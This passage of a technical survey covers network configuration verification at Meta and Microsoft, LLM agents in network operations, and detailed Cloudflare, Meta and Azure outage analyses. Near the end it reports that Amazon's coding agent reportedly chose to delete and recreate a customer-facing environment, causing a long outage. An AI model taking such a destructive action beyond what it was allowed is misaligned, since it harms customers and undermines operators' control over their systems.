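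The row about backup routes compares the same change in both kinds of region, but the 30 days included six rounds of review with more than 40 comments, whereas the hour covers only the implementation. The last row compares one successful project with the longest earlier ones. Engineers also told the researchers that they used to need about 26 weeks to produce, validate and deploy a configuration, while Aura's software runs for about 95 seconds. Those 95 seconds don't include deployment or human review, which now take up most of the time.

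**Errors in the compiler.** A compiler guarantees M(C) ⊆ S only if it has no bugs, and Aura's had some. Meta loads the compiled configurations into emulated switches running its own switch software and waits until they have exchanged routes. A program then checks that every route appears where the policy requires it and nowhere else. Ramanathan and colleagues list 11 problems found this way. Nine were in the compiler, including leaks of internal prefixes to the layer connecting the buildings. The other two were in the BGP software, which lacked one required action and could crash while reading a configuration.

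Some errors would have had no effect until something else failed. In one case, a drained switch did not pass on the routes to the network's management addresses. If a second switch failed, engineers would lose remote access to the rack switches below, even though a path through the drained switch still existed.

The checks missed at least one error, in a policy for sending traffic to a server. An operator had entered an IP address that belonged to a switch, so traffic for the switch went to the server instead. The emulation confirmed that the route spread as the policy required, but did not test whether the address was correct. The specification itself was wrong, so S ⊆ G failed. Meta planned to add a check of who uses each address.

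Aura does catch one kind of mistake in the policy itself, which is leaving a path out of a ranking. Suppose an engineer ranks path P1 above P2 and P2 above P4 but forgets P3. If the compiler gave P3 a default preference of 100, P3 would tie with P1 or P2 if either also had 100, so the effect of the omission would depend on numbers the engineer never saw. Aura instead prompts the engineer to rank P3 explicitly, much as Clarify prompts for where a new rule belongs.

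Engineers still write and review the policies, and Aura covers only routing inside data centres. A different team maintains Meta's ACLs in a separate policy system, so Aura could correctly announce a route to a service while an ACL that met its own specification blocked the traffic. Ramanathan and colleagues call detecting such conflicts an unsolved problem. They describe the errors they found but do not report how many policies were affected, so no error rate can be calculated.

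### Failures counted before installation

Meta has published a failure rate for another of its systems, Matryoshka, which generates complete switch configurations, including addresses, port assignments and BGP connections (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026). It has been in use for six years and supports almost 900 data-centre networks. Engineers describe the network they want, and Matryoshka always compiles this description from scratch, so the result does not depend on earlier runs.

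A separate service tests the output against fixed rules, including rules on port speeds and routing policies, before it reaches any switch. Over one year, 12,100 outputs passed and 589 (4.6%) failed, even though the compiler was mature and contained no language model.

This rate does not tell an operator how many faulty configurations reached the network. Suppose the rules detect a share d of all faulty outputs. The number that slip through is then

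589 · (1 − d) / d

About 65 faulty outputs would have passed if d were 90%, and 589 if it were 50%. To estimate d, Meta would need to examine a sample of the outputs that passed.

Cai and colleagues also report daily tests that compare Matryoshka's output with the expected result for a known input. The tests passed 568 times and failed 46 times, a success rate of 92.5%. The published rate is 96.4% because it excludes 25 failures caused by problems outside the system. Excluding them is reasonable for judging the software, but both kinds of failure delay an engineer waiting for a configuration.

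Cai and colleagues are unusually open about incidents. In 2020, a bug deleted all IPv6 prefixes for a certain type of link and put every fabric switch in a region at risk of misconfiguration, so they strengthened validation. In another incident, a maintenance program read Matryoshka's database during a long update, treated the incomplete data as a sign of failed devices, and raised alarms that shut devices down. The team then made database updates much shorter.

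A third incident shows why the output is hard to check. Engineers added a rule to block certain prefixes in one type of data centre, but the rule also filtered the wrong prefixes in others because they shared the same code. A list of essential prefixes would have helped, but Matryoshka generates those prefixes, so the same error could have appeared in both the configuration and the list. Cai and colleagues suggest more abstract rules, based on naming conventions or typical prefix lengths. These are less exact but do not depend on the software they check.

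Other requirements have never been written down. Before a data centre opens, someone has to choose a rack position for each switch and decide which fibres connect the switches. Engineers at Meta traditionally did this by hand, using "judgment never written down", according to @Scale's *Physical Network Design at Scale* (2026), which describes how Meta automated the work. An automated system can apply that judgment only after someone has expressed it as rules, so a rule that everyone forgets to mention will be missing from every design.

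### Checking live switches at Microsoft

Microsoft's best-known tools check existing configurations and forwarding rules. *Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) describes two that the company uses in its Azure cloud. SecGuru has checked ACLs since 2013, and the newer RCDC (Reality Checker for Data Centers) checks switches' forwarding tables.

Both translate network policies into logic and use automated theorem proving. Microsoft Research associates this approach with its solver Z3. To check an access control list (ACL), the solver searches for a packet that the ACL permits but the policy forbids, much as Minesweeper searches for a network state that violates a property.

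RCDC gives each switch a "local contract" that describes what its forwarding table should contain. For example, the contract might require a rack switch with four links to the layer above to spread all outgoing traffic across them. If a fault leaves the switch using only one link, it loses three quarters of its outgoing capacity and all its redundancy. A ping would still succeed, but checking the forwarding table against the contract reveals the fault immediately.

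Lightyear also derives global properties from local checks, but it checks route filters, whereas RCDC checks the resulting forwarding tables. RCDC can check switches separately and in parallel, without a consistent snapshot of the whole network. Because it reads tables from live switches, it does not depend on a model of BGP or on the approved configuration being the one installed. A wrong table will violate the contract whether the cause is a bad policy, a failed installation or a bug in the switch. But the tables describe only the current state, so RCDC might not reveal a leak that occurs only after a link fails.

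Software derives the contracts from the design of the data centre, so engineers do not have to write a specification for every switch. This works because large data centres follow a regular pattern. The network of the company with two providers has no such pattern. The layout of R1, R2 and R3 does not imply that the company must not carry traffic between its providers, so someone would still have to write that down.

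Padhye and colleagues report that Microsoft uses these checks before changes, during live monitoring and when revising old policies. Years of use suggest that Microsoft finds the tools worth keeping, but don't show how many errors they catch or miss.

The Register's *Microsoft reveals network simulator that keeps Azure alive* (2017) reproduces two years of Microsoft's data, in which software bugs caused 36% of network outages and human error caused 6%. Neither figure measures how often someone misunderstood a goal. Misreading a request and mistyping an address could both count as human error, while a fault in a compiler would count as a software bug.

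The figures do help explain why Microsoft built an emulator, CrystalNet. Like the emulation that Krentsel and colleagues tested, it runs the vendors' real switch software, so it can expose bugs that a verifier's model leaves out. *Microsoft Runs a Simulation of the Entire Azure Network to Prevent Outages* (Branscombe, 2017) explains that nobody can build a physical copy of a network as large as Azure's just for testing.

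### Language models in use

Meta also uses language models to manage its network. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin et al., 2025) describes Confucius, which connects several agents to the company's existing management tools. It had been running for two years, and engineers had built more than 60 applications on it.

Confucius represents each task as a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps joined by arrows that never lead back to an earlier step. Taking a switch out of service might look like this:

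```
find the switch -> check spare capacity -> write the change -> validate -> ask an engineer
                -> find affected services ----^
```

The agent can look up capacity and services at the same time, but it cannot write the change until it has both results. The graph makes it harder for an agent to skip a step, which was a common problem when GPT-4o had to plan several intents at once in ChatGosen. The graph cannot prevent an agent from choosing the wrong switch in the first step, and every later step would then rely on that choice.

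The agents can also retrieve stored information instead of relying only on what the model learned in training. For critical operations, Confucius uses Meta's existing validation tools, and a further set of tests checks for regressions in Confucius itself. It also provides standard ways for the agents and engineers to interact. This division of labour resembles ChatGosen's.

The count of 60 applications shows that teams at Meta found Confucius useful enough to adopt, but it does not measure how many of the applications can change live devices or how often an agent misinterprets a request. It also treats an application that summarises alarms the same as one that edits route maps, although an error in the second could do much more damage.

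*An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (Lin, Zhou and Yu, 2025) describes a research system meant to let people without networking expertise manage their networks in conversation. All three researchers also worked on Confucius, but success at Meta would be weak evidence that this system is safe, because a network engineer who sees a wrong command can reject it, while a lay user may not be able to tell that it is wrong.

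*How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* reports on 105 engineers who built and ran a temporary network for a public exhibition, using 21 racks of equipment from different makers. They had a chatbot that could search technical documents, enter commands on the live devices and use the ticket system where engineers recorded problems and tasks. The engineers' evaluations of the chatbot were 68.1% positive.

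This result is more realistic than a benchmark score because it comes from a real network with real faults. However, it was a demonstration network with many experts who could catch mistakes, so it differs from a commercial network in ordinary operation. The ratings measure helpfulness, which is only loosely related to correctness. An engineer might rate a partly wrong answer highly because it pointed to the right device, or rate a correct answer poorly because it came too late.

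Operators have not reported a translation error rate, the share of requests for which the resulting specification or configuration does not match what the person meant. Meta's 4.6% for Matryoshka measures rule violations, and the chatbot's 68.1% measures satisfaction. To measure translation errors, an operator would have to take a random sample of requests, ask the people who made them what they wanted, and compare their answers with the results.

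The sample would have to be fairly large. If none of n sampled requests contains an error, the true error rate is, with 95% confidence, below roughly

3 / n

An operator who wants to show that fewer than 1% of requests go wrong needs about 300 requests without an error. A large cloud company could collect these in a few weeks at the rate Tian and colleagues report, which is hundreds of ACL tasks a month. A company that makes five changes a month would need five years and would probably replace the language model several times during that time.

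### Networks outside the largest cloud companies

Telecom operators often describe how automated their networks are on a scale from the industry association TM Forum, which runs from level 0 (fully manual) to level 5 (fully autonomous). *Network Management Agent Concept* (2026), a proposal for an internet standard, places typical operators' networks at level 2 or 3. Their automation mostly follows policies that people wrote and reacts to events. To reach level 4, a network must also keep checking whether its services meet their goals and correct itself when they do not.

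In the energy example, software at level 2 or 3 could put a cell to sleep whenever its load fell below a threshold an engineer had chosen. At level 4, it would also monitor the effect on service and wake the cell if a target was at risk. This would protect the valley behind the hill only if one of the targets concerned coverage there.

The levels describe how much of the work software does, but they are easily mistaken for a measure of quality. A network in which software quickly applies wrong changes could rank above one in which engineers catch those changes first. When an operator reports reaching level 4, readers learn little about its error rate unless it also publishes the number of automatic changes and the number that people had to reverse.

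ETSI's proof-of-concept trial with Huawei, Deutsche Telekom and China Telecom is evidence that an intent owner and an intent handler can work together. But a trial covers few of the unusual requests, old equipment and simultaneous changes that a live network has to handle over several years.

Evidence from ordinary companies comes mostly from vendors. In an undated study, Cisco analysed the data-centre networks of 28 customers who use its policy-based system. Engineers sort applications into groups and write "contracts" that define which groups may communicate. Cisco found that outdated settings and drift were pervasive in all the networks. Contracts that lacked one of the two groups they were supposed to connect were among the most common problems. The system did not enforce these contracts, but an engineer reading the list could easily assume that it did.

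Most of the customers also had trouble configuring the connection between the policy-based network and the outside world. Cisco sells software for managing such networks, so it has an interest in showing that customers need help, and these 28 customers may not represent its others. But the results reflect poorly on Cisco's own product, which makes them more credible than a success story would be. They also suggest that Meta's or Microsoft's experience may not apply to smaller companies, which cannot assign a team to audit the data, write the tests and repair the compiler.

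## Outages caused by automated configuration changes

Operators rarely publish how often their changes go wrong, but some explain individual outages in detail, so their reports are better evidence of causes than of frequency. Several of the most detailed reports come from Cloudflare, which publishes configuration text that other companies keep private. In the incidents below, the engineers knew what they wanted, but errors occurred in the configuration, the safety checks or the installation. None of the operators' reports mentions an AI, so this section treats the incidents as failures of conventional automation and of the people working with it.

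### Nine deleted lines

Cloudflare used to send some IPv6 traffic for a data centre in Bogotá through Miami, so a router in Miami announced the Bogotá prefixes to neighbouring networks. After an upgrade made this unnecessary, the company used its automation software to remove the announcements on 22 January 2026. Herdes and Strickx (2026), in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*, print the resulting change, which deleted one line from each of nine export policies. In shortened form, the change to the policy for the neighbour Telia was:

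```
policy-statement 6-TELIA-ACCEPT-EXPORT
  term ADV-SITELOCAL-GRE-RECEIVER
    # the minus sign marks the deleted line
    from
-     prefix-list 6-BOG04-SITE-LOCAL
      route-type internal
    then
      (add four informational communities)
      accept
```

A policy statement is Juniper's equivalent of a route map, and a term is one of its entries. The "from" part of a term lists conditions, all of which a route has to meet. The term used to accept only routes that were on the Bogotá prefix list and had the type "internal". The engineers wanted it to accept no routes, but without the prefix list it accepted every route of type "internal".

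Deleting a condition can only widen a rule, because every remaining condition is one that the old matches already met. Deleting the whole term would have given the intended result. The mistake is easy to make because removing a prefix list is often correct. Juniper's software treats several prefix lists in one term as alternatives, so the effect depends on how many are left:

| Prefix lists in the term | Routes it accepts |
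|---|---|
| Bogotá and a second data centre | Internal routes to either data centre |
| Only the second data centre | Internal routes to the second data centre |
| None | All internal routes |

The term "internal" is also broader than it sounds. On Juniper routers it matches every route that is not external, including routes learned over BGP from other routers in the same AS. Cloudflare's routers use BGP to share the routes they learn from peers with each other. The Miami router therefore began to announce all the IPv6 prefixes that Cloudflare distributes across its backbone, the network connecting its data centres.

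One of the prefixes was 2a03:2880:f077::/48, which belongs to Meta. Public routing archives show it with an AS path ending in 3356 13335 32934. Reading the path from right to left shows that Meta (32934) announced the prefix to its peer Cloudflare (13335), which announced it to Lumen (3356), one of Cloudflare's providers.

This violates a broader version of the no-transit goal. A network may pass routes from peers and providers only to its customers, so every route r that it announces to a peer or provider must satisfy

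¬FromPeer(r) ∧ ¬FromProvider(r)

Traffic for other companies' networks then flowed into Miami and congested Cloudflare's link to Atlanta, which slowed or dropped some of its own customers' traffic. Cloudflare also had packet filters that accept only traffic for its services and customers, like the ACL suggested earlier for the link from Provider A. At the peak, these filters discarded about 12 gigabits per second. This was worse than a detour for the networks whose prefixes had leaked, because the discarded packets never reached them.

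The leak began at 20:25 UTC, and the network team started investigating 15 minutes later. At 20:50 an operator reverted the change by hand and paused the automation on that router. Without the pause, the automation could have installed the faulty change again, because it stayed in the code repository for almost another hour.

### The query that would have found the leak

The incident is a failure of M(C) ⊆ S, because the configuration violated any reasonable specification of what Cloudflare wanted. The configuration may also have failed to fulfill the original request, because routes to Bogotá are internal routes too, so the new term still accepted them if they reached Miami over the backbone.

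Herdes and Strickx mention no verifier, but the printed term is enough to write queries that would have exposed the error:

| Search for a route that | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| is on the Bogotá list and that the new policy accepts | An internal route to a Bogotá prefix |
| comes from a peer or provider and that the new policy accepts | Meta's 2a03:2880:f077::/48 |
| the new policy accepts and the old one rejected | The same route |

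The third query is the most practical. It needs no record of where each route came from, only the two versions of the policy and the knowledge that this change was supposed to remove announcements. In symbols, the requirement is

Accepted_new ⊆ Accepted_old

Batfish and Campion can compare policies in this way, but the result depends on how the tool models the configuration. A verifier that modeled "route-type internal" as excluding routes learned over BGP would have approved the change.

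The problem was harder for a human reviewer to spot. The diff consisted of nine deletions, each naming the Bogotá data centre, as the request seemed to require. It did not show the dangerous condition that remained after the deletions.

Cloudflare corrected the automation and announced several further safeguards. It plans to make its export policies reject routes that carry the community tag of a peer or provider, much as entry 10 of TO-B does for the company with two providers. The rejection has to come before any term that accepts the same routes. Cloudflare is also adding an automatic check for "empty or erroneous policy terms". A check that looked only for terms without conditions would have missed the faulty term, because it still had the condition "route-type internal".

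A longer-term plan is to use a BGP extension in which neighbours declare their relationship, such as customer and provider. Routers then mark routes from peers and providers and announce them only to customers, even if a policy permits announcing them to others.

Cloudflare had already made nearly the same mistake by hand. On 17 July 2020, engineers trying to move traffic away from Atlanta deactivated a prefix list instead of the term that contained it (Cloudflare, 2020). The term then matched every route and raised each route's local preference to 200. Routes to servers in other cities had a local preference of only 100, so traffic for those servers went to Atlanta. Total traffic fell by about half, and the outage lasted 27 minutes.

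Afterwards, Cloudflare decided to limit the number of prefixes on its backbone connections and changed the local preference of routes to local servers. Both measures reduce the damage such an error can do on the backbone, but they do not prevent a term from losing its last prefix list. In 2026, the routes leaked to outside networks instead.

### A rejection in the wrong place

Cloudflare's outage of 21 June 2022 came from the order of rules. The company wanted to add informational communities to its "site-local" prefixes, which its servers use to reach each other and the servers of customers. Most routers received only this addition. On the spines, a layer of routers inside 19 of the busiest data centres, the change also rearranged a policy, as Strickx and Hartman (2022), in *Cloudflare outage on June 21, 2022*, show:

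| Position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Upper part of the policy | Site-local terms | Terms for other prefixes |
| Middle | Terms for other prefixes | REJECT-THE-REST |
| Bottom | REJECT-THE-REST | Site-local terms |

REJECT-THE-REST has no conditions, so it applies to every route that reaches it, and no route could reach the site-local terms below it. Clarify addresses this problem of rule placement for new rules, but these terms were already in the policy. Strickx and Hartman do not explain what moved them.

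The spines stopped announcing the site-local prefixes, and all 19 data centres went offline at 06:27 UTC. These sites made up 4% of Cloudflare's locations, but the outage affected half of all requests. The engineers lost direct access to the sites and had to use backup procedures. Some then overwrote each other's repairs, so the fault kept returning until 07:42.

Cloudflare had put the change through a dry run, had several engineers review it, and rolled it out in steps. But the rollout reached data centres with spines only in its last step, two and a half hours after it began. The earlier sites had an older design, so success there gave no evidence about whether the rearranged policy worked.

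The outage therefore belongs under M(C) ⊆ S as well. The check Cloudflare lacked was a comparison that allowed the communities to change but required, for every route r,

accepted_new(r) = accepted_old(r)

Any site-local prefix would have been a counterexample. The diff marked the moved terms with exclamation marks, but a reviewer had to notice that one of them was a reject term and work out which terms now came after it.

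Cloudflare promised to include the newer design earlier in its rollouts and to restructure the policy so that a wrong order could not have this effect. It also planned an automatic "commit-confirm" rollback, in which a router returns to its old configuration unless someone confirms the new one in time. The rollback works even if the new configuration locks engineers out of the router.

### An empty value that meant everything

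Some customers bring their own IP addresses to Cloudflare, which announces the prefixes for them. When a customer wanted Cloudflare to stop announcing them, an employee used to remove the prefixes by hand. In early 2026 Cloudflare automated the removal as part of "Code Orange: Fail Small", a programme meant to replace risky manual changes with safer automatic ones.

A regular cleanup task was supposed to ask the company's address database for prefixes awaiting deletion and then remove them. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, print the code. The task sent a request with the right keyword but no value:

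```
/v1/prefixes?pending_delete
```

The server limited its results to prefixes awaiting deletion only if the keyword's value was not empty. The value was empty, so the server ignored the keyword and returned all the customers' prefixes, which the cleanup task began to delete. The Miami leak also involved a selection that covered everything because its condition was missing.

The task started at 17:56 UTC on 20 February. By the time an engineer stopped it at 18:46, Cloudflare had withdrawn about 1,100 of its customers' 4,306 prefixes from BGP. At that rate, it would have withdrawn all of them in a little over three hours.

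Stopping the task did not bring the prefixes back. Many customers could re-announce their prefixes through Cloudflare's website, but about 300 prefixes had also lost settings on Cloudflare's servers. Engineers restored the last of those settings at 23:03. The hosting service Laravel (2026) found its prefixes locked in a "Withdrawn" state and had connectivity problems for about three hours and 15 minutes. Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as six hours and seven minutes, although their timeline is an hour shorter.

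The request to delete the prefixes that customers had given up was correct, but the software carried it out wrongly, so this is another failure of M(C) ⊆ S. Here, though, a verifier had no proposed configuration to examine, because changes to the address database took effect on the network immediately. Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would follow on the website but not a program that deletes prefixes on its own, and the artificial data in its test environment did not reveal the error.

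A simple query before each deletion would have been enough:

Deleted ⊆ Requested for deletion

Cloudflare instead planned a "circuit breaker" that stops prefix withdrawals when they are too fast or too numerous. This would have limited the damage in February. It would be less useful against an error that removed a single wrong prefix, because that error could stay below the threshold even though it would fail the query.

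Cloudflare also decided to define the format of such requests more strictly and to apply database changes as snapshots, which it can deploy gradually and undo quickly. It has since announced that the Fail Small programme is complete.

### When the safety check approves the change

A check existed but failed in the outage at Meta, then called Facebook, on 4 October 2021. Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) traces the outage to the system that manages the capacity of the company's global backbone. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command to find out how much capacity was available. The command instead took down every backbone connection, according to a passage from the report quoted in *FB Outage AAR I* (Chapman, 2021).

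The command caused the disconnection. An audit tool was supposed to stop commands like this one, but a bug prevented it from doing so. Communications of the ACM overstates the bug's role when it writes that the bug "started it all".

When the backbone failed, Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into addresses, could no longer reach the data centres. They responded by withdrawing their own BGP announcements, so nobody outside could reach them even though they still worked. According to Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, the outage lasted about six hours and also affected engineers' everyday tools.

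The company never published the command or explained the bug, so the incident is hard to classify. If the tool predicted that the command was harmless, R(C) = M(C) failed, because the real network did something the model excluded. If the tool predicted the harm but did not block the command, M(C) ⊆ S failed, and nothing enforced the result. An independent limit on how many backbone connections one command may take down would have helped in either case. Richard mentions continuous validation and disaster-recovery tools among the company's later concerns, but does not mention a specific repair to the audit tool.

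Microsoft has been more open about a similar failure, in which Azure's West US region lost its connection to the outside world on 23 July 2026. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) quotes the company's review. Engineers wanted to repair one optical device, but the software that works out which equipment a repair affects wrongly included every such device on the links out of a data centre.

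The next program checked whether one of the data centre's two redundant paths would stay up. It tested each device separately. Isolating a device on path 1 is safe because path 2 remains, and isolating a device on path 2 is safe because path 1 remains. Every test therefore passed, although isolating all the devices together left no path. The requirement applied to the whole change:

up(path 1) ∨ up(path 2), after all isolations

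The first program translated the repair request incorrectly, so M(C) ⊆ S failed. The safety check missed this error because its model did not include the combined effect of the isolations, so R(C) = M(C) also failed.

Monitoring was also misleading, since the physical links and the connections between routers still looked healthy. Automatic rollback failed because it needed the connection that the change had cut. Barua (2026) reports in *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* that engineers started a manual rollback after three hours, and that all services had recovered after just under five. OpenAI's infrastructure provider had an outage matching this one, and OpenAI had problems for longer (OpenAI, 2026). During the recovery, the provider's automatic attack protection began to drop traffic, which caused a second wave of errors.

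A later Azure incident violated D = C, the condition that the devices run the approved configuration. On 30 September 2026, Microsoft was updating pairs of redundant gateways, one gateway at a time. Its software marked the first gateway of a pair as healthy after it had restarted but before it had retrieved its routing configuration. The update then moved on to the second gateway, and some customers lost their connection because neither gateway had its routes. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), the gateways fell back on locally stored configurations after about 30 minutes. Microsoft plans to update the second gateway only once the first has recovered its routes.

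### Outages attributed to AI

There appears to be no documented case from 2026 of an AI agent causing a network outage by changing the network's configuration. The closest cases involve other kinds of systems. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division reportedly let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use. Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026) reports an outage of about 13 hours. According to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls.

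These explanations are compatible, since an agent can choose a destructive action and access controls can fail to prevent it. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a failure at Amazon's shopping website in which an agent relied on an outdated internal wiki for its advice. As far as is known, neither incident involved routes or packet filters.

Many people also suspected AI in November 2026, when banks, airlines and Microsoft's email service had outages within days of each other. The US Homeland Security Secretary suggested that AI systems that write code might be contributing. Walker's *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (2026) found that the companies mostly blamed software updates and bugs, and that the incidents appeared unrelated. The grounding of flights across the United States did involve a network change. According to Scripps News' *FAA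 leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026), the head of the aviation authority later told Congress that the cause was a new router installed on a faulty fibre line.

AI may have contributed indirectly to these outages. In eNCA's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026), Senator Mark Warner argues that AI tools now find security flaws so quickly that companies have to repair many at once, on systems that were not built for so many changes. His explanation is plausible but would be hard to prove for any single outage.

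The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that agents configure networks safely, because operators still limit what agents may do. For example, *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reports that the company is extending its AI agents from the radio network to the rest of its operations but still requires human approval for critical changes. If an engineer rejects an agent's faulty proposal, the public never learns of it. If the engineer approves it and an outage follows, the operator may record the cause as human error.
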